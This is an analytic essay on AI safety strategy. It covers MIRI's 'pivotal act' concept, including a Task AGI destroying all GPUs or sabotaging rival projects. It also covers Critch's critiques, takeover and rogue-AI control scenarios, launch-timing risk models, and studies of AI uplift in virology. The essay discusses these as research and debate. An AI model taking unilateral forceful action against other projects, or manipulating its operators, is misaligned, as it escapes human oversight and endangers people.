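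In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky warned that an AI's limits would be hard to maintain. More power helps with almost any goal, so designers would have to remove the AI's reasons for acquiring it in many parts of the system. Restricting the AI to one subject might not work either, because it could often derive the missing skills from more general ones. One suggested design, the "behaviorist genie", would understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but have little or no ability to model human minds. It would presumably find it harder to manipulate its operators, though it could still kill them with a badly designed machine.

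Choosing a Task AGI also brought back the problem of how to keep the programmers from ruling the world, which Yudkowsky had tried to solve in 2004. Programmers who build a Sovereign are tempted to misuse it mainly during development, before it has given them any special power, but the operators of a Task AGI face the temptation every time they give it an order. Goertzel's AI Nanny would also have had limited intelligence, but it would have made its own decisions while it guarded humanity, whereas a Task AGI leaves those decisions to its operators.

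### When the plan changed

People who knew MIRI remember the change differently. In the 2025 discussion of Dai's post, one participant recalled a deliberate switch around 2016 but was not confident of the date. Another dated the plan for a Sovereign to 2004, give or take three years, and did not know when Yudkowsky had dropped it.

Documents from the period help date this shift. In early 2013 MIRI rewrote its charitable purposes so that it would build a superintelligence itself only "as necessary", but the machine it described still had humane and stable goals of its own. Yudkowsky was still talking about Friendly AI when he met Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei that year. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (Raemon, 2022) dated Arbital's article on the pivotal act to 2015. Yudkowsky last edited *Limited AGI* in February 2017. That November, MIRI published a strategy built around a "minimal"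 aligned AGI, with only the abilities needed to end the period in which somebody might destroy the world with AI. Humanity would then have a stable period to think about its future.

Yudkowsky had therefore worked out much of the new approach by 2015, and it was MIRI's public strategy by the end of 2017. These are the dates when he and his colleagues wrote the ideas down, and he may have changed his mind earlier. The term "pivotal act" spread later. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, began hearing people discuss pivotal acts only in 2020, and they became a common topic after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021.

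### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Until November 2021 the definition also covered disasters, such as an AI wiping out humanity. An editor then narrowed it, with Yudkowsky's agreement, because researchers had no short name for the good events alone.

The article lists several possible pivotal acts. A Task AGI might prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising, perhaps only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It might copy human researchers into computers and run them very fast, or design nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results. The article also counts a way to make people significantly smarter than anyone alive, and does not say that an AI has to produce it.

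The example of fast researchers shows what Yudkowsky had in mind. If a Task AGI uploaded fifty people and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed, each would have about 27 years to think for every day that passed outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the act alone would not save anybody. But it would greatly improve their chances, since otherwise they would be racing everyone else at the same speed.

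A merely useful result is not a pivotal act. The article's examples of such results include curing cancer, proving a famous mathematical conjecture and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Someone who took part in discussions at MIRI recalled suggesting that an AI could earn billions, and being told that a pivotal act had to be much bigger. The money could pay for safety research, but it would only add to many other sources of funding, and rival developers would carry on as before. Curing cancer would also leave the danger from AI unchanged.

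Yudkowsky wanted a strict definition because he feared that people who received grants for AI safety would choose easier subjects, such as unemployment among truck drivers, and then argue that these affected human survival indirectly. This kind of argument could justify almost any research. Unemployment, for example, might slow growth, slow growth might make countries more hostile, and hostile countries might start an AI arms race.

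The article explains the threshold by returning to his comparison with dealing cards, in which red aces are friendly superintelligences and black aces are hostile ones. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither would dealing the cards 1% more slowly be pivotal.

One reader of Raemon's post thought this threshold pushed people toward heroic schemes. He argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly by adding layers of protection at many points, and seldom by a single dramatic intervention. Thirty small measures, each removing 5% of the remaining risk, would together remove about 79% of the original risk, but only if they reduce it independently and permanently. A defender of the term replied that AI would destroy the world by default and that no smooth process was leading humanity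 away from this outcome. Raemon was unsure about the whole approach but thought it forced people to ask whether their plans, taken together, would ever end the dangerous period.

### From the threat to the tool

The idea of a pivotal act keeps much of the 2008 argument. A Task AGI that performs a pivotal act meets the condition Yudkowsky set for limited AIs in his 2008 chapter, because it keeps people from building unlimited ones. He also still expected the first project with a sufficiently powerful AI to have one chance to use it well before others caught up.

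But this AI had to protect people from other AIs, not replicators. On Arbital, nanotechnology is something a Task AGI might build to stop other AIs or to scan human brains. Yudkowsky had already described nanotechnology as an AI's tool in 2008, but in the same chapter he still asked whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. The order matters much less if only an AI is likely to master nanotechnology.

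Removing nanotechnology from the list of independent dangers also removed an important reason to build AI. The possibility that replicators might kill everyone within decades gives people a reason to want a superintelligence even if nobody else is trying to build one. A pivotal act mainly protects people from other AI projects, so they would not need one if all the projects stopped. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes a similar qualification, presenting a pivotal act as the obvious use for an AI capable of advanced science and engineering "if it makes sense" to build such a system at all.

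### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI too weak to threaten anybody could not perform a pivotal act. By then he was very pessimistic, and wrote that he would accept an AI that completed a large enough task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with rival developers. He guessed that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, and that weaker and weaker groups would join them as computers and algorithms improved. He wrote that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. A developer who built a safe but weak AI would gain nothing by it, because somebody else would build a stronger one. He compared such an AI to a sponge, which is perfectly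 safe but would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

To show how much power a pivotal act would need, Yudkowsky used the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train most AI systems. He said he did not recommend it, because nanomachines would have to find the chips in many complicated places, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He thought the example slightly overstated the power required, but used it because people would find any real proposal politically unacceptable.

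Yudkowsky then asked why people would need an AI for the job. People can probably already do any task that is easy enough for a weak system, and they have not managed to stop AI development because other people of similar ability oppose them. An AI that could overcome this opposition would have to do things its operators could not work out themselves. He concluded that it would be powerful enough to kill them if its goals were wrong. Designers could not leave out the dangerous abilities, because the abilities needed for the job would also work for harmful tasks, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

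Testing would not solve the problem either, because good behaviour under safe conditions might not carry over to dangerous ones, as he had argued in 2013. Developers also could not let an AI practise a pivotal act a thousand times, because people would notice the failed attempts. He compared an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down.

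Yudkowsky argued that no weak pivotal act exists, partly on the grounds that people had looked for one and failed. This is limited evidence, since few people had looked and most of them shared his view of the problem. His argument is more persuasive for an AI that has to act alone. A modest AI might still help by giving governments evidence of danger or making a ban easier to enforce. He dismissed one such proposal, to improve public debate by having the language model GPT-4 post scientific arguments on Twitter, but its failure would not show that every combination of weak AI and politics must fail.

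A commenter who had worked on computer hardware thought a lack of time and materials would hold back a pivotal act even if the AI was brilliant. To melt the world's GPUs, the AI would first have to design nanomachines, the machines that make them and probably a new factory. Even ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some took a year during it. He expected the equipment to then fail for unexpected reasons, so engineers would have to rebuild it. Meanwhile, rivals would hire away employees, and a government might seize the project.

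He also mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It attacked one kind of equipment and probably took two governments to create, yet by the best estimate he knew of, it destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to stop every competitor. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories to avoid the slow work of building factories. If the commenter was right that no such shortcut exists, a hostile AI would face the same delays as a group attempting a pivotal act, and people might have months or years to notice either. This would weaken the case for a sudden act by one group.

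### Critch on the harm of planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch considered a group that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. The group might hack into competitors' computers and delete their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run mass media campaigns against them, or threaten to do these things unless the competitors stopped. Critch thought such a plan could do harm long before anyone had an AI capable of carrying it out.

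Such a group would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Critch expected other institutions to distrust the group and refuse to cooperate with it. As the group grew, its members would begin to distrust one another, especially new employees who questioned the plan. If they ever obtained a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down, and might act rashly.

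The plan would also affect people outside the group. Other companies would learn from former employees that a rival was prepared to destroy their equipment. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could accidentally hurt people. Critch thought they would respond by racing harder and taking more risks. In 2008, Hanson had given a similar warning about talk of total victory.

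Critch agreed with much of the reasoning behind pivotal acts. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue after someone had built a safe AGI, one of them would probably build an unsafe one. But he denied that the builders of the first AGI therefore had to stop the others themselves. He thought that before they were able to do so, they would probably develop other surprising abilities, which they could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. Critch even thought humanity should develop ways of destroying the hardware of an AI that escapes control, but he did not want AGI developers planning to use them.

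Some people had told him they were joking when they talked about melting every chip factory, but he had met at least a dozen who were serious. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the idea.

Several readers thought the real disagreement was about politics. One wrote that supporters of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments, and were not making the logical mistake he claimed. On this view, saying that stopping AI is the United Nations' job does not help if nobody can get it to care about the danger. Another challenged Critch to start with something easier, such as a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

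A third reader saw a trade-off between technical ability and political power. A group with unlimited amounts of either would not need the other, but any realistic plan would need some of both. The more a group could achieve through politics, the weaker and safer its AI could be. This view leaves more room for cooperation than *AGI Ruin* does, and it fits Critch's suggestion that developers should use early AI systems to win over outsiders.

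Another reader asked whether anyone would have to shut down the other projects. He suggested that the developers of a safe AI might use it to distribute vaccines quickly against engineered diseases, or threaten to switch off only those AIs that attacked people. He acknowledged that safety measures might slow the careful project enough for less careful ones to overtake it. His proposal, like Yudkowsky's "easy" local strategy of 2008, depends on defence keeping up with attack.

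### Many actors instead of one

In June 2022 Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepted that humanity needs a large change of direction, without assuming that one person, company or AI should bring it about. His simplified example was an "AI immune system", in which the Internet would become far more secure and a worldwide network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

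If one institution imposed this system, Critch would call that a pivotal act. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which some companies and governments would design the devices and others would install them in their own territory. This process would not change the whole world at once, and people would have less reason to fear a single group. He admitted that coordinating so many participants would be very difficult and did not predict that they would succeed.

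Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer, and said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening these plans are. Other commenters doubted that software able to recognise a rogue AI could be safe from a much more intelligent hacker. One compared the devices to missiles, because an electromagnetic pulse might need an explosive charge, and asked whether the system would fire into China or Russia when it suspected a rogue AI there.

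These are serious problems for the immune system, and Critch had said that it needed many more details. But they do not refute his claim that companies become more reckless when they expect a rival to attack them. A group that accepted everything in *AGI Ruin* would still have to count this recklessness among the drawbacks of its plan. On the other hand, Critch's process requires governments to agree before anyone builds an unsafe AI, which Yudkowsky did not expect.

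### A ban as a pivotal act

MIRI itself later turned to governments. At the end of 2020 it reported limited progress in the research begun in 2017, and said that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about this approach. In 2023 it made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, as it explained in a January 2024 strategy update.

In the 2025 discussion of Dai's post, Habryka described such a ban as the pivotal act that MIRI was now working on, perhaps to be followed by a programme of intelligence amplification. In this usage, a pivotal act does not require an AI. The person who had once suggested earning billions objected that MIRI's researchers had believed in the earlier discussions that only an aligned AGI could do something large enough, and had rejected proposals that relied on weaker forms of nanotechnology.

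Whether a ban fits the Arbital definition depends on how people use the delay. Raemon complained in 2022 that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delayed AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter answered that a delay could count if somebody also had a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if the plan needed six years to produce a lasting solution. The Arbital article treats a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

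The ban would also have to be strict. By Yudkowsky's reasoning in *AGI Ruin*, an agreement among the leading companies would not be enough, because hardware and software would keep improving until smaller groups could build an AGI. In 2008 he had thought that plans requiring everyone's cooperation were hopeless. The ban Habryka described, combined with intelligence amplification, is close to what Dai had proposed around 2011 as an alternative to building Friendly AI.

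## Whether AI should come first, and how soon

A ban lasting decades conflicts with Bostrom's 2003 advice to build superintelligence "as soon as possible". But someone could agree with him that AI should arrive before nanotechnology and still support a long ban. If the first assembler were fifty years away, people could spend forty-nine years making AI safer and still build it first. The early texts did not distinguish the claim that AI should come before nanotechnology from the claim that it should come soon. Arithmetic helps to separate the two claims. The numbers are invented for illustration unless a named writer supplied them.

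### The order of arrival

Suppose AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology has a 30% chance if people face it alone but only a 5% chance if a safe AI is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, if AI comes first, and 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, if nanotechnology comes first. AI should therefore come first even though it is more dangerous, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008.

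This assumes that AI is equally dangerous in either order. Developing AI first would lose its advantage if hurrying to build it before nanotechnology raised the risk from AI above about 63%. Developing nanotechnology first would also be better if the extra years let researchers cut the risk from AI below about 32%.

The better order also depends heavily on how much a safe AI would help. If it reduced the risk from nanotechnology only from 30% to 25%, developing AI first would give a 37.5% chance of survival, and a rise in the AI risk from 50% to 54% would be enough to make developing nanotechnology first the better choice.

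The two risks may also have common causes, such as distrust between governments. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, AI kills everybody with a probability of 20% and nanotechnology with a probability of 10%. In a careless one, the probabilities are 80% and 50%. The averages are still 50% and 30%, but a world that has survived nanotechnology is more likely to be a careful one, so it has a better chance of surviving AI. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both rises from 35% to 41%. If AI comes first and a safe AI cuts the nanotechnology risk to 5% in both worlds, the chance is still 47.5%, but the advantage over nanotechnology first is only about half as large as before.

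### How long to wait

For timing, let *r* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the planned AI, and let *a*(*T*) be the probability that the AI kills everybody if its builders wait *T* years before launching it. Humanity then survives with probability

*S*(*T*) = e^(−*rT*) × (1 − *a*(*T*)).

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving it. Waiting a little longer helps if the yearly fall in *a*, divided by (1 − *a*), exceeds *r*. If *a* is 50% and safety research lowers it by one percentage point a year, the threshold is 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%. The builders should launch at once if the background risk is above 2% a year, and wait if it is lower.

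If the AI risk keeps falling by a point a year until it reaches zero, three levels of background risk give very different answers:

| Background risk per year | Best delay | Survival if launched now | Survival after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5% | About 17 years | 50% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 50 years | 50% | 90% |

The choice of date hardly matters near the threshold, but farther away a wrong choice can greatly reduce the chance of survival. At a background risk of 7.5%, for example, waiting ten years would reduce that chance from 50% to about 28%.

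The highest figure in the table comes from Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast. If his 70% chance of extinction was all background risk, spread evenly over the sixteen years to 2015, *r* was about 7.5% a year. Delay would then have been justified only if safety research cut a 50% AI risk by almost four percentage points a year. This reading favors haste, because he gave an overall chance and no yearly rate. He also still thought the danger from AI was easy to avoid, and if *a* is close to zero, waiting gains little at any level of background risk.

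Bostrom's estimate in 2002 was lower. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he gave no period and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. Spread over a century, 25% comes to about 0.3% a year, and part of that is the danger from superintelligence itself. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile if research lowered a 50% AI risk by even a sixth of a point a year. His minimum estimate therefore gives weak support to his advice to get superintelligence early. He would need either a much higher background risk or a reason to think that delay would not make AI safer. Yudkowsky later gave such a reason, arguing that faster computers make AI easier to build but not easier to make Friendly. If that effect outweighs the benefit of safety research, *a* rises with time and waiting makes things worse.

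The background risk would not be constant either, because replicators can't kill anybody before assemblers exist. Suppose that *r* is 0.2% a year until the first assembler arrives in year 30 and 7.5% a year afterwards, and that the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. In this case AI should come before nanotechnology but not soon, because the best launch date is year 30, just as the background risk rises. Launching then gives humanity about a 75% chance of survival, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

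### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. The risk of nuclear war in a world full of missiles is an example. A step risk, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from making a particular change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. In the formula above, *r* is a state risk and *a* is a step risk.

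In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) derived the same rule for when to stop waiting. He also pointed out the surprising consequence that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch the AI however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else will certainly kill them. This conclusion follows from the assumption, but it is not a reason to launch soon, and people might find other ways to lower the background risk.

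Binder worked through a case in which research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. By his rule, the builders should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk started at 50%, that would take nearly forty years. He was nonetheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

A single government might reasonably accept more risk. If it put the danger to its own survival at 1% a year, it would launch under the same rule once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder noticed that safety research could then do harm. If a published technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch, even though humanity as a whole would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

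His example requires more than one possible builder, whereas the formula assumes that somebody can choose *T* for the whole world. Rivals can remove the benefit of waiting even if nanotechnology poses no risk. Suppose a careful team could launch now with a 50% risk or next year with a 49% risk, but there is a 5% chance that a careless rival will launch first with an 80% risk. Waiting lowers the chance of survival from 50% to about 49.5%. The rival may be making the same calculation about the careful team, so both might hurry even though both would prefer an agreement to wait.

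### Economic growth as a reason to hurry

Economists have asked whether faster technological progress in general makes catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner began *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) with a model of state risk, in which each level of technology has its own yearly chance of catastrophe. As long as progress continues, society passes through every level, and faster progress means less time at each dangerous one. Stopping at a dangerous level guarantees a catastrophe eventually. They imagined a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous biology of the past century again, and if such setbacks kept happening, they would presumably not survive.

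In their second model, wealth strengthens the effect. Poor people will accept a dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls, as some economists expect pollution to do. In one simulation, with a current risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's long-run chance of survival was about 65%. A sudden leap ten years ahead raised it by about 0.7 percentage points. A single added step risk of about 1% would cancel this small gain.

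Their result applies when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Rushing AI ahead of safety research would be closer to this case than to balanced growth. They also cite an estimate that the annual chance of human extinction from natural disasters is below one in 870,000, so the asteroids that worried Moravec are almost no reason to hurry.

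Speed may not matter for step risks. If inventing a technology carries a fixed risk, people face that risk whether they invent it this year or in twenty years, and they can avoid it only by never inventing it. Speed makes things worse if dangerous experiments become riskier when many happen at once. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage stating that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That is an argument against permanent stagnation, but a positive rate could still be lower than the present one.

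Readers had raised two objections in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft. Carl Shulman argued that countries spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that they may go on doing so however rich they become. This is again the problem of rivals, which the model leaves out by having one planner set safety policy for everyone. Another reader imagined growth stopping for a thousand years and expected the yearly risk to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That depends on how dangerous existing technology is. The reader has a point about nanotechnology, since stopping before anybody builds an assembler would keep the yearly risk from replicators at zero.

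The economist Charles Jones considered AI specifically in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, a planner can run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and must decide when to switch it off. The student thesis *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* describes his question as how rich people would have to become before they stopped using the AI. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

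*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern using a standard measure of risk aversion, θ. When θ equals one, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above one, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never exceed a fixed ceiling. A planner with θ above one tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. A planner with θ at or below one tolerates much more, and faster growth raises the tolerable risk further. So two people who agree about every danger could still disagree about how fast to proceed because they value wealth differently. Longer life raises the tolerable risk more than wealth does. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom notes that Jones's planner accepts a far greater total risk if the AI also reduces deaths from other causes.

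### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 working paper is about those deaths. In 2002 he recommended a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. The survival formula above measures that probability. In the new paper, he instead considers how long people already alive can expect to live. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because without it everyone alive today will die within a few decades.

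He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would prefer an immediate launch to none unless the AI was more than 97% likely to kill everybody, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on near-total success against ageing. It also depends on the assumption that the only alternative to launching immediately is never launching.

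For people who care only about their own lives, ordinary mortality takes the place of the background risk in deciding whether to delay AI. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. In the earlier example, with a 50% AI risk falling by one percentage point a year, waiting was worthwhile only if the background risk was below 2% a year, so these people would want to launch at once. People who cared only about humanity's survival could agree with them on every fact about AI and nanotechnology, but would still want to wait for decades if the yearly extinction risk was 0.2%.

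Bostrom calculates the best delay under many assumptions. The figures below come from the forum version of his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for an AI that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The columns show the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year, and each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| What people value | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
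|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a successful launch twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years worth less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Bostrom considers it a robust pattern that long delays are worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at an intermediate rate. The table supports him when research is fast, since every row in the last column gives a delay of three or four years. When research is slow, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back as the assumptions about value change. Nobody knows which column describes AI safety, so the model can't be used to determine how long to wait.

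Bostrom's suggestion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once somebody has a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He would therefore move quickly until that point and then pause, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. The pause would last longer if the system kept failing safety tests. This is more cautious than his 2003 advice, but it assumes that researchers can make a nearly finished AI safe. If Yudkowsky was right that they have to build Friendliness into the foundations, they would gain much less by reaching that stage quickly. The pause also requires a leading developer with time to spare, and Bostrom thought that any lead in early 2026 was only a few months.

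People now alive who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later one. Healthy young people can wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay before launch. He accepts that an old person might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake, but thinks younger people's concern for their parents would roughly balance this.

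These calculations leave out future generations. Bostrom notes that he had shown in another 2003 paper, on what is lost by delaying technology, that even very long delays could be right for someone who counts future people equally, if the delays reduced existential risk. In the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyse how to minimise that risk but left this for later work that might never appear.

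Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as support for going faster, even though it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. A reply conceded that concern for existing people alone was not the correct standard, but defended studying it as one part of a more complicated moral view. Someone who holds such a view would still have to weigh the millions of deaths from old age during a few more years of waiting against a small reduction in the chance that there are no future generations.

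## What became of the feared hazards and the hoped-for remedy

The argument for hurrying depended on how dangerous the other technologies were and how soon they would arrive. The nanowar Yudkowsky predicted did not happen, and nobody has built an assembler or a nanomachine that can copy itself in the wild.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Wrong |
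| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| Bostrom: superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanowar before 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: a self-improving AI surpasses people in 2020 | Wrong |
| Singularity Institute, 2000: its own AI passes human intelligence between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
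| Kurzweil, 2000: self-replicating nanotechnology at least one decade away, probably more than two | Right so far |
| Joy, 2000: within twenty or thirty years, a disturbed person could design a new disease on a computer and make it | Still open, with no known case |

Humanity's survival is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast of nanowar, because he gave people up to a 30% chance of surviving and only survivors can check the forecast. The fact that nobody came close to building the weapons is much stronger evidence against it. If several countries had built assemblers by 2010 and narrowly avoided a war, his reasons for haste would look fairly good. Without assemblers, the yearly risk from nanowar was close to zero throughout the period, and rushing out an AI to prevent one would have added danger with no benefit.

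Drexler's forecast about design was more accurate. In 1986 he expected automated systems to design things too complex for human engineers, whether or not anybody had built a machine with human-level intelligence. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, later judged that this had come true so early that people took it for granted. That judgment was not independent, but engineers do rely on such software to design computer chips. They have not used it to build the complex nanosystems that Drexler thought it would make possible.

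### Why nobody has built an assembler

Assemblers might be physically impractical, they might be possible but very hard to build, or too few people may have tried. Josh Hall, who wrote a book on nanotechnology, favoured the last explanation. He wrote that productive machinery built to atomic precision had fallen out of favour, and that people who thought they could get the same results by a shortcut had even attacked the idea. He thought AI researchers had made a similar mistake by building particular skills into machines instead of studying how a machine could learn them. AI researchers have since returned to machines that learn, with great success, but nanotechnology has had no comparable revival.

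In *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a writer who worked in materials science doubted that a lack of intelligence was the only obstacle to nanotechnology. Moving individual atoms means overcoming strong forces between them, and predicting the result becomes much harder with every particle added. He compared the task to building any chosen Lego model by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. He also thought nanotechnology was unnecessary to the case for AI risk, since a machine smarter than people could take power by manipulating them and rigging elections.

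Defenders of nanotechnology pointed out that living cells are already self-copying molecular machines. A biologist replied that cells are a poor model for Drexler's machines. Cells join a few dozen standard parts into chains, mostly in water, and use a lot of energy to keep themselves in working order. They also make frequent mistakes. He estimated that about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have an amino acid out of place. Another participant answered that jets fly in ways no bird can, so engineers may not share evolution's limits. That comparison is a fair reason not to call assemblers impossible, though it doesn't suggest that one will be built soon.

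Someone else in the discussion quoted a physics professor who said that grey goo already exists and "It's called bacteria." The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in twenty minutes. At that rate, the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food long before then. A defender replied that machines supplied with electricity and purified materials could still copy themselves very quickly, though the operation would look more like a mine or a construction site than a swarm. If he was right, inspectors would have something to look for, and replicators would be easier to control than Bostrom feared.

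The closest thing to a newly designed replicator has come from biology. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that AI had helped design complete working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. These viruses need living bacteria to multiply, so they are far from the tough artificial organisms Drexler imagined. But people can now use AI to design something that copies itself, which makes biology a better place than nanotechnology to look for the danger these writers had in mind.

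Drexler himself turned to AI. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he recalled that for years people could discuss advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and said it was now "the other way around". He was describing what people were willing to talk about, and did not say nanotechnology had become impossible or safe.

Drexler also doubted that superintelligence would arrive as a single agent with its own plans for the world. He expected many systems that each provide a service within limits of time and resources. His example was a translation program that knows everything about history, chemistry and human motives, but only translates text. Other services would develop new systems, so AI could speed up its own development without any one machine trying to become more powerful. Drexler worried more about what people would do with such services. On his account, protection from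 other dangers would come piecemeal, and attackers would have some of the same tools.

### AI arrived first, without Friendliness

Powerful AI came before advanced nanotechnology, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had wanted. But they expected this order to help only if the AI was safe. Developers now have systems that write software and answer expert questions in many fields, but they have no way to guarantee that any of them is Friendly as the institute defined the term in 2010.

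The powerful computers that Yudkowsky feared came from the ordinary chip industry instead of nanotechnology, and developers used them to train neural networks whose reasoning they only partly understand. His view that computing power could replace understanding has held up much better than the dates he predicted, although the catastrophe he expected to follow has not happened.

None of these systems is a superintelligence, so their effects cannot confirm or refute the claim that a safe superintelligence would protect people. They do give evidence about whether AI on the way to superintelligence helps defenders as much as attackers. Biology and computer security offer the most evidence so far.

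### Biology

Fears about AI and biological weapons rested at first on written and computer-based tests. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and could even outperform experts. These results fit Joy's warning that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, but the tests did not measure whether a novice can do the physical work.

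In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

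So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site ran the trial, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that there was probably no large effect as of mid-2025.

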